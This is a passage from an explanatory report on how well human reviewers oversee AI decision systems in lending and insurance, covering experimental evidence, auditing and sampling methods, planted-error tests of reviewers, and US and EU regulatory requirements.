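Green and Chen's result is nevertheless typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

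The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
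| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This would explain why reviewers seem to help least with the tasks an institution has most reason to automate. Reviewers may therefore add little to default predictions, which models have been good at for years.

The type of participant made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, which weakens the argument that professionals would do better than the online workers and students in many of these studies. A stronger defence of review is that researchers choose tasks that suit a laboratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that these may not represent how firms use AI.

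The experiments also mostly predate today's language models. About 85% of the results came from decisions between fixed options. People and AI working together did significantly better in the few tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, than in the decision tasks. The average gain in these creative tasks was 0.19, which could be due to chance. An insurer might therefore benefit more from having a claims handler write letters with a language model than from having one approve the model's decisions to refuse claims.

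### Lenders who can use their own knowledge

Field experiments let people use what they know about real borrowers. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. In December 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that let them change the recommendation to reflect their own expertise and private information.

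Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came almost entirely from the most obscure customers, private companies without accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies, and for private ones with such accounts, the suppliers' discretion made no measurable difference.

Discretion made payment worse where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted slower payers to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment can't weigh that risk against the extra orders, and a reviewer who accepts slower payment to win orders will look careless if her employer counts only defaults.

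This is the best evidence that lenders' discretion can improve on a credit model, but the experiment was short and compared more discretion with less, since suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendations too. The researchers had not registered their comparisons between types of customer in advance, and one researcher sat on the platform's advisory board. Trade credit also differs from a bank loan, since it lasts only weeks and usually carries no interest.

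Car loans gave a very different result. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) analysed an experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to the software or to a human underwriter, and made some 140,000 loans. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable (29.1% against 26.4%) and 6.8% less likely to default, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

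The software also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest on average, so part of the lender's gain came from its customers.

The underwriters' incentives explain some of the difference. The lender had stricter rules for risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan, and they approved many risky loans just below the limit at low interest rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was eight percentage points lower when the software had made the decision.

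The experiment by Jansen and colleagues shows that an underwriter's judgment can cost a lender money even when the alternative is a system from 2013. It compared people with software, so it does not show what happens when an underwriter checks the software's work.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a review process closer to the one banks use. It draws on records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI system uses more than 20,000 variables, with some help from language models, to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

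For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit from the officers' decisions with an estimate of the profit from the AI's recommendations. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed. The median effect was almost zero, and the officers increased profit in 52% of cases. But the middle half of the results spanned more than six percentage points, so the officers' decisions had a large effect on the profit from individual loans, even though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

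The officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, such as the reason for a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. They also did slightly worse in the half hour before dinner.

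The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out bad borrowers whom the officers refused but the AI would have accepted. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. The company had brought back human reviewers in 2023 because the AI was rejecting too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. Part of the officers' job was to find good borrowers among the applicants it rejected, which is harder than confirming obvious approvals.

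A reviewer can also be useful without improving the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice from AI and a human banker. The study found that giving the banker the final say did not lower the quality of the advice and made customers more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky, which left them better off. But customers who trust a banker's advice more will presumably also follow it when it is bad.

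### Automation bias and undue distrust

A reviewer can fail by trusting the system too much or too little. Too much trust, known as automation bias, lowers *h*. It also lowers *f*, because a reviewer who never overrides the system never spoils a right decision. Too little trust, which researchers call algorithm aversion, raises *f* because the reviewer rejects outputs that are better than her own judgment.

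The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both problems among professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. A third had no AI, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw those of a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

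The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. In the lending version, each had received a sum of money, tripled it and decided how much to return. The bankers earned more if they picked an applicant who had returned more.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. But participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it gave that applicant a clearly better grade. They earned no more with the AI than other participants did without it, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

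The recommendations still influenced whom participants chose. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, but a bank's staff might ignore most of the useful advice and still be influenced by the AI's bias.

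The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This seems right for the kind of oversight tested. But returning money in a game is not much like repaying a loan, and the bankers could not question the applicants.

Automation bias may be a bigger danger with a very accurate system. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a better system can lead to worse results. Suppose a lender's system gets 5% of decisions wrong. An alert reviewer corrects 60% of those errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions, so the final error rate is about 3%. The lender then buys a system that gets only 4% wrong, and the reviewer relaxes. She now corrects 10% of the errors and wrongly changes 0.2% of the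 correct decisions, so the final error rate rises to about 3.8%.

Short experiments may miss this effect. Green and Chen's participants judged 40 loans and the bankers made 12 choices, while a claims handler may see more files than that in a morning. After a month, she might become bored or learn which repairers' reports the system misreads. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses this problem in the design of trials. It records, among other things, whether a study's researchers measured how effects changed as the same person kept using the algorithm.

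### Evidence on the proposed remedies

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. In Green and Chen's experiment, telling people which facts had raised or lowered the predicted risk did not make their estimates more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing how confident the AI was. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

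One encouraging exception is a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, reported in Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*. Loan decisions improved significantly when decision-makers had both a machine's explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. A plausible reason is that an explanation is useful only to someone who can check it. If the software flags an applicant's income as unstable, a loan officer can use two years of bank statements to check whether that is true. Without such records, the officer has to trust both the score and the explanation.

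Reviewers do slightly better when they decide before seeing the advice than when they see it from the start. Green and Chen had one group estimate each loan's risk, look at the model's prediction and then revise the estimate. That group's revised estimates scored 0.813, compared with 0.802 for people who saw the prediction from the start. The 0.813 was the best result of any group, but below the model's 0.823.

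Most of the benefit was already present in the group's first estimates, made before they saw the model's prediction for that loan. These estimates averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model. The group had apparently learned from its predictions on earlier loans. A lender might therefore get much of the same benefit by having new credit officers practise on old files alongside the model, which would cost less than having every officer decide every case twice.

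Feedback made participants' estimates worse. Another group, told after each estimate whether the borrower had defaulted, scored only 0.779 on average. After seeing the first outcome, many participants began to answer as though they had to guess yes or no, and estimates of exactly 0% became 2.8 times as common. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so a sensible estimate of 20% never looks quite right afterwards. It might be better to tell a loan officer that nine of the 50 borrowers she rated at 20% defaulted, but Green and Chen did not test feedback on groups of loans.

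Training people to question the system has had more promising results. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on loan evaluation. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Encouraging disagreement could easily have raised *f* as much as *h*, so the improvement in accuracy suggests that these officers could tell good recommendations from bad ones. The same encouragement might worsen the decisions of the Italian and German bankers, who already ignored too much good advice. In interviews, some participants in the Italian and German experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which seems more useful for them than encouragement to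 disagree.

Rewards are harder to judge because they can both help and hurt. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly evaluating its loan officers on the default rate of the loans they approved, as well as the number. Afterwards, the officers made better use of what they had learned in interviews, and personal connections harmed their decisions less. But fatigue and complicated applications harmed their decisions more, perhaps because the new rules demanded more thought. Other changes at the company that year could have contributed to these results.

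Paying reviewers for accuracy is not enough to make them skilled. Green and Chen's participants and the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more for better answers, but neither group did as well as the advice it received. An insurer that pays handlers for accurate reviews should also give them shorter queues and the repairer's original report.

Many firms send people only the cases in which the system is uncertain, which saves a lot of work. A lending case study by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes human judgment as indispensable in ambiguous cases. In the car loan experiment, however, people did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on risky and complex ones. Sending the underwriters only the hardest applications would have given them the work they did worst.

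Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning model, using more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of his findings, the officers used fewer of the recorded facts than the model, combined them in simpler ways and gave more weight to the most striking ones. A person would therefore find an application with 30 relevant figures difficult to assess.

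The suppliers with the slider did best with customers who had little public information about them. A case can be uncertain because its facts are complicated or because some are missing, and a person has an advantage only when she can supply a missing fact. A lender should therefore send its credit officers applicants with little credit history, such as recent immigrants and new businesses, and be more willing to leave complicated cases to the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could also be negative.

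### When private information justifies an override

The studies in which people worked with a model's recommendations differ in what the people knew that the model did not.

| Study | System | What people knew that the system did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Decision trees, 2019 | Nothing | Better than people alone, worse than the model alone |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Decision trees, 2023 | Nothing, except gender and nationality with the fair AI | No higher earnings than without AI |
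| Costello and colleagues | Neural network, 2018–19 | What suppliers had learned from dealing with customers | Fewer payment defaults, mainly among obscure customers |
| Chen and colleagues | Machine learning with some use of language models, 2024 | What applicants said in a half-hour interview | Close to zero on average, better when officers recorded such information |

Only the Chinese lender's system is recent, and its officers were reviewing loan recommendations. None of these four studies shows how well a claims handler would catch mistakes in a language model's summary. Those mistakes may be easier to catch, because the handler can check the summary against the original report, whereas someone reviewing a default prediction doesn't yet know the outcome.

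Evidence from medicine gives some support to the idea that private information matters. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. A health insurer should consider this when deciding whether to show its clinicians a patient's history or only a billing code and a recommendation.

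An override is worthwhile only if the reviewer has information that is new to the system and predicts the outcome strongly enough to change the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 8%. The model gives an applicant a risk of 12% because she missed three payments, and she tells the credit officer that she was in hospital at the time.

Of 1,000 applicants with the same score, 120 would default and 880 would repay. Suppose 10% of those who would default and 30% of those who would repay can show that illness caused their missed payments. Of the applicants with this evidence, 12 would default and 264 would repay. Their default risk is 12 ÷ 276, or about 4.3%, so the officer should approve the loan.

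If the evidence were almost as common among future defaulters as among other applicants, the answer would change. If 10% of defaulters and 12% of the others could show it, the risk would be about 10.2%, still above the limit. The applicant's story would be equally true and sad in both cases, so officers find it hard to tell the two cases apart without looking at how earlier borrowers with similar explanations behaved.

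The officer must also avoid counting the same fact twice. The model has already raised the applicant's risk for her missed payments, so an officer who marks her down for them again makes the prediction worse. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which people did this. An explanation of the score can help by showing the officer what the model has already taken into account.

Finding private information costs money. If an officer earns £25 an hour, a half-hour interview costs £12.50. If one interview in ten changes the decision, each changed decision has to be worth at least £125 to the lender, which is plausible for a £10,000 loan but not for a £200 one. An interview is more likely to change the decision if the applicant is just above the risk limit, where a single new fact could change the result, so a lender can interview these applicants before those with a predicted risk of 40%.

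A specialist's advantage may not last. The suppliers' knowledge added little when the customer had a social media account, and Costello and colleagues suggest that credit models had begun to use such sources. If officers keep recording that illness explains missed payments, developers can add a question about illness to the application form, and the model will soon weigh the answers more consistently than the officers do. The officers would then need to spend their time on information the form still omits.

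People who want money also have good reason to supply favourable information. One customer in the suppliers' records promised that "we will eventually pay you guys". A customer about to go bankrupt could have written the same sentence, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the customer will pay, unless the supplier knows from experience that this customer keeps its promises. A hospital discharge letter is much harder to fake. The repairer's report gives the handler who suspects a burst pipe a reason to override the refusal, and she has a better reason if the repairer kept the split section of pipe.

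## Auditing AI systems and their human oversight

An auditor checks whether the firm can show that its controls worked, whereas a validator tests whether the model is sound, for example by measuring how often the home insurer's system is right to refuse a claim. If the insurer requires a handler to read the repairer's report before she confirms a refusal, an auditor would pick a past refusal and look for evidence that she opened the report. If she didn't, the control failed, even if the refusal was correct.

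An audit is an independent examination of evidence that a system and the controls around it meet stated criteria. A firm that kept no record of who approved what can fail even if its model is excellent. Undemanding criteria, such as requiring only that a reviewer clicked a button, can allow a firm with a poor model to pass.

### Internal auditors, hired auditors and supervisors

| | Internal audit | Hired outside auditor | Supervisor's examination |
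|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from the business, but on the firm's payroll | Outside the firm, but the firm pays and may not hire it again | The firm neither chooses nor employs the examiners |
| Access | Almost all records and staff | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law lets the supervisor demand, which is usually a lot |
| Consequences | Managers have to respond, and the board hears about it if they don't | Depends on who reads the report | The supervisor can order changes, impose fines or restrict the business |

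Internal auditors know where to find a firm's unflattering records and can return every quarter, but they may hesitate to attribute a fault to a target that the chief executive set. An external auditor has less reason to fear the chief executive and may have seen the same fault at other firms, but the firm decides what the audit covers. An insurer could pay for an audit of its model's accuracy, leave out its claims handlers' workload and publish the favourable result, so readers should check an audit's scope before its conclusion. Supervisors visit each firm less often, but they can notice when several insurers that use the same vendor have the same problem.

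### The knowledge an audit team needs

An audit team needs to understand the business, statistics and the law, and few people know all three well.

A team of statisticians and lawyers who have never handled a claim might read several hundred refusals, see that each file gives a reason the policy allows, and report no faults. They would miss the burst pipes that the system wrongly summarised as gradual seepage, because gradual seepage is a valid reason to refuse.

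Claims experts would recognise burst pipes, but without a statistician they might choose files to audit from the complaints department. If 12 of 30 such files contained a mistake, the experts would learn very little from that 40% error rate about refusals in general, because customers mostly complain when they think a refusal is wrong.

An audit team without a lawyer can confirm that staff followed the manual but fail to notice that the manual is illegal. For example, if a Californian health insurer's manual let unlicensed staff refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, every such refusal would be unlawful, even if staff followed the manual exactly.

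### An audit of a claims system

Suppose the home insurer's claims system refused 10,000 claims of more than £1,000 last year, and a handler had to approve each refusal. Internal auditors want to know whether this control worked.

The auditors begin with an inventory. They compare the claims department's list of its AI systems with the invoices from software vendors. The invoices include a charge for a document summariser, which nobody had listed because it didn't count as a model.

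For AI agents, the inventory has to cover more than models. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told a group of US state insurance regulators that a modern system may also include its prompts, memory, tools and permissions, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by 59% when they were given ten times the computing budget, without retraining. The institute also found that the number of servers that let agents make payments had risen from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. The auditors therefore record what the insurer's agent may do and spend, as well as which model it uses.

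Next, they settle the criteria. "Handlers use good judgment" is not a useful criterion, because no record could contradict it. "A handler opens the repairer's report before approving a refusal" is much better, although meeting it doesn't guarantee that the handler understands the report.

The auditors then choose 299 refusals at random from the letters the insurer sent to customers. They use the letters rather than the AI system's log because they also want to find refusals that are missing from the log.

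For each refusal, the auditors compare when the handler opened the report with when she approved the refusal. In 41 cases, or 14%, she approved the refusal before opening the report. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 10% and 18%. Most of those refusals may have been right, but the insurer can't claim that a person checked them.

The auditors also look at overrides. Handlers reversed 600 refusals last year, and 150 of these involved one repairer, who always puts the cause of the damage on the last page, but nobody told the developers. Imsirovic's advice on predictive AI was to check whether monitoring leads to action, since "a dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence", and the same is true of a record of overrides that nobody reads.

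Interviews can provide explanations that are missing from the logs. One handler tells the auditors, without her manager in the room, that the report takes 40 seconds to load and she has only 72 seconds for each file, so she approves the refusal first and reads the report if she has time. When they ask her to show how she would pause the system, she finds that she doesn't have permission.

A useful finding gives the criterion, what happened, the cause, the likely harm, and who will fix it by when. Here, the cause is the daily target, and the executive in charge of claims agrees to lower it by June. If the auditors had reported only the 14%, her manager would probably have emailed everyone a reminder to read reports.

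### How many decisions to sample

The auditors chose 299 refusals because they wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one example of any fault that affects 1% of refusals. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions include no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% fault, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

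The smallest whole number that works is 299.

If the auditors find nothing, they can be fairly confident that the fault affects less than 1% of refusals. But 1% of 10,000 refusals is 100 households. To be as confident of finding a fault that affects one refusal in 1,000, they would need to read 2,995 files, which is more than most audit teams can.

A sample of this size is also more useful for detecting a fault than for estimating how often it occurs. If three of the 299 refusals are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

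A claims expert who suspects where the fault lies can greatly reduce the number of files auditors need to check. Suppose the 100 bad refusals are all among the 1,000 that involve water damage. The fault affects 10% of that group, so checking 29 randomly chosen water damage files gives the same 95% chance of finding it. If the expert guesses wrong and the fault is in theft claims, the auditors will miss it in those 29 files, so they should still take a general sample.

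The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they would miss it in 40% of the affected files, they need to review 498 files instead of 299. A larger sample doesn't help if nobody on the team can tell a burst pipe from seepage.

### Checklists and tests of oversight

Auditors can easily check that a handler opened a report, but it is much harder to establish whether the handler's review catches mistakes, and auditors disagree about how much evidence to ask for. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two approaches to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

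An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that the overseer is adequately trained, that she has been told about her tendency to trust AI too much, and that there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but the handler with 72 seconds per file could be trained, know about automation bias and still approve refusals without reading them.

The alternative is to test overseers empirically. Researchers watch them work for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should. This produces much better evidence, but it is expensive and requires people who know how to run such studies. A result from credit scoring may not apply to insurance claims, and it is unclear whether a firm should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer, such as fairness,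 which has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist's results are unclear. That seems sensible, but a clear result can also be wrong, so an insurer should test the reviewers whose mistakes would do the most harm even if they satisfy every item on the checklist.

The paper also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm can always justify its choices afterwards. One way to limit this is to make the firm describe its oversight in advance. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, provide a template for doing so. It separates the task from the oversight of the task, and it asks who the overseers are, what they monitor, how they assess risks and decide, and how they can intervene. The firm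 answers these questions for each of three layers of oversight. The home insurer's answers might begin like this:

| Layer | Overseer | What she monitors | How she can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Claims handler | Individual refusals and repairers' reports | Reverse a refusal |
| Systemic | Business owner | Error rates and patterns in overrides | Restrict the system or have developers retrain it |
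| Compliance | Compliance officer | Complaints, and whether refusals follow the law | Require changes to the system or the procedure |

An auditor can compare the completed template with what happens in practice. If the handler's row lists the power to reverse a refusal, but the handler can't do so in the software, the auditor has a finding before reading any claims.

The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on banking or insurance. In the hiring example, it showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A firm can discover that from paperwork alone, but no template can show whether oversight is effective, which Gaube and colleagues define as making harm less likely and less severe.

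### A test with planted errors

The insurer can test directly whether its reviewers catch the system's errors by planting some in their files. A claims expert prepares 100 files in which the system's recommendation is wrong, and the auditors mix them with 1,900 ordinary files over a month. The reviewers know that such tests take place but not which files are planted. The software holds back decisions on the planted files, so no customer receives a refusal because of the test.

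Suppose the reviewers catch 62 of the 100 errors. A standard way to allow for chance is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.62, *n* is 100, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so the interval runs from about 52% to 71%. If the board had decided beforehand that reviewers should catch at least 75% of errors, the reviewers have clearly fallen short. If it had required 60%, the test can't show whether they met that standard. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 planted errors.

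The auditors also have to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors. If 5% of the system's decisions are normally wrong, reviewers who catch 62% of the errors reduce the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than about 3.3% of the correct decisions.

The choice of errors matters as much as the number. A developer might plant an error that anyone would notice, such as a claim for a £3 million carpet, while a claims expert would plant a subtler one, such as a summary that describes a burst pipe as seepage. The insurer should also keep planted errors fairly rare, because reviewers who find something wrong with every other file will probably become more alert than usual.

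The audit should also look at individual reviewers. If five people each saw 20 planted errors and one of them caught only four, she may need help, or she may work the night shift, when nobody is available to answer her questions. Large differences between reviewers also make the interval too narrow for predicting how well next year's reviewers will do.

### What US bank examiners ask

US supervisors have mostly asked banks to describe their oversight. In *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, Tolomia (2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine bank examination by July 2026. Examiners asked how banks structure human review, what technical limits they place on models, and whether they have kill switches. They also asked which people or roles could step in when a system failed, and requested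 documented backup plans.

Another concern was whether AI tools use information without authorisation. For example, a bank's lending assistant might answer a question about an applicant by looking at her spouse's account.

By October, regulators had added questions about whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The OCC's November framework gave its examiners more guidance on AI.

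These questions are a good start, but a bank can truthfully say it has a kill switch even if nobody has ever used it. An examiner would learn more by asking when staff last tested it, how long the system took to stop, and who handled the waiting loan applications. Tolomia describes the process as mainly fact-finding, and the agencies had not required specific practices.

### The NAIC's bulletin and AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

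US states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can choose to issue. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for responsible AI use that covers governance, risk management, internal controls and oversight of suppliers. According to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026), enough states had adopted the bulletin by April 2026 for regulators to turn to implementing it.

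The NAIC has developed a set of questionnaires for examiners to find out whether insurers follow such programmes. It renamed them from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to avoid confusion about their purpose. Regulators can choose whether to use them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is not a certification scheme, a rating or a new law.

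The version the working group released in late August has four parts. In the first, an insurer counts its AI systems in each area, such as claims or underwriting, and the models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact. In the other three, it describes its AI programme, gives details of high-risk models, and lists the data they use, from driving behaviour to aerial images of roofs. Examiners can stop after the first part if the insurer has few risky uses of AI.

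An insurer can't avoid these questions by keeping a person in the process. The American Council of Life Insurers suggested excluding algorithms that don't make decisions autonomously, but according to NAIC minutes, the working group rejected this because such systems still influence human decisions. The working group was right, because the exclusion could have kept the 41 refusals that a handler approved before opening the report out of the examination, simply because a handler had approved them.

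For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer must disclose whether there is a human in the loop, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because an insurer that halved its claims department may have nobody left with time to review the system's decisions. The draft supplement doesn't require insurers to report what share of errors their reviewers catch, but state regulators may adapt it to add that question.

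Imsirovic told the regulators that when insurers are asked about governance, their most common answer to him is that a human is in the loop. They usually say this in conversation, with little documentation. He would want an insurer to show him a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a reasonable minimum, but an insurer with 10,000 refusals a year can almost certainly find one good example, so testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would be more convincing.

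Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the supplement in March 2026. Some used it in already scheduled examinations, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to treat a pilot request partly as an early examination, because their answers may influence what examiners look at later. The NAIC planned to revise the supplement twice more and consider it for adoption at its autumn national meeting.

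### Testing for unfair discrimination in Colorado and New York

Two states have gone further than the NAIC on discrimination. Colorado's SB 21-169, a 2021 law, bars insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex or other protected traits. External data includes credit histories and shopping habits. A worse outcome for one group counts as unfair if differences in risk and cost don't fully justify it.

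Colorado's detailed rules require insurers to keep an inventory of these data sources and models, test them for unfair discrimination, and document the methods, results and any corrections. The rules have applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to private car and health insurers since October 2025. The 2025 extension did not include home insurance.

The rules leave insurers a lot of choice about how to test. In September 2023, Colorado published a draft regulation that specified a test for life insurers. They would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates by race. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would have to look for the variables responsible. Colorado had not adopted this draft when it extended the other rules in 2025.

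New York's insurance regulator set out its expectations in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which covers underwriting and pricing but not claims. An insurer should check whether a system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative. It should test the system before using it, regularly afterwards, and whenever it materially changes the system. The letter interprets existing law, so an insurer that ignores the letter risks breaking the rules against discrimination.

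An auditor in either state should compare people's final outcomes as well as the model's outputs, because reviewers can introduce a gap that the model didn't have. Suppose a model would accept 700 of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. If underwriters then accept another 60 from one group and 20 from the other, the acceptance rates become 76% and 72%, a four-point gap that a test of the model's outputs alone would miss.

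### Auditing a supplier's model

Audits are harder when the insurer bought the model. A vendor may refuse to reveal its training data or how the model works, and it can change the model suddenly. The NAIC's model bulletin therefore encourages contracts that give the insurer audit rights or copies of reports by qualified auditors, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. A large technology company may refuse to negotiate these terms with a small insurer. Bank examiners also ask about the vendor's subcontractors and how the bank would separate itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised.

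An insurer can test a model's outputs even without access to the model itself. Suppose it keeps 500 old claims with known answers and runs them again after an update. The new version changes 17 answers from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only 2.8 percentage points, but if the update were equally likely to make an answer better or worse, at least 17 of the 20 changes would be for the worse only about once in 800 times. The insurer has good reason to go back to the old version, if the vendor still offers it.

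This kind of testing shows that something has changed but not why. It also duplicates work if 50 insurers each test the same product. In December 2025, an NAIC working group proposed a framework for regulating the vendors themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) reports. The version discussed in 2026 covered vendors of data and models for pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies.

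The working group received 11 comment letters, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). Commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control, that states might not keep vendors' filings confidential, and that the framework would duplicate existing filings. They also wanted an objective definition of a "material change" to a model. The certification objection is strong because a vendor can't know whether an insurer will use a car insurance pricing model for motorhomes. But the vendor can attest to how it built and tested the model, and the insurer can take responsibility for how it uses the model.

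Companies that make general-purpose models may soon be audited. The news outlet News From The States reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the work and its pitfalls.

Banks and insurers that build on these companies' models could benefit from such audits, particularly if they can read the reports. An auditor might find, for example, that a company lets too many employees alter a model without approval, which no customer could discover by testing the model's outputs. But the auditor would not have tested the model on the home insurer's claims, so the insurer would still need to test it on its 500 old files, with someone who knows the right answers.

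## Certification of systems, management processes and people

Audit reports are long and usually confidential, so customers, business partners and regulators often want something shorter. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised party that a system, a management process or a person meets a standard, so an insurer that advertises "certified AI" could mean any of the three.

| Subject of the certificate | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
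|---|---|---|---|
| A system | EU declaration of conformity for a credit model | The provider has concluded that the model meets the AI Act's requirements | Whether an outsider would agree, and whether lenders use the model well |
| A management process | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm has working procedures for managing AI | Whether any particular model is accurate |
| A person | UK certificate of fitness | The employer considers this person honest and competent for the role | Whether the person has examined any particular system |

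### Conformity assessment of credit and insurance systems

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk AI system must carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on the EU market or into use. The provider checks the system against the AI Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, the provider does this without an outside body, a procedure the Act calls internal control.

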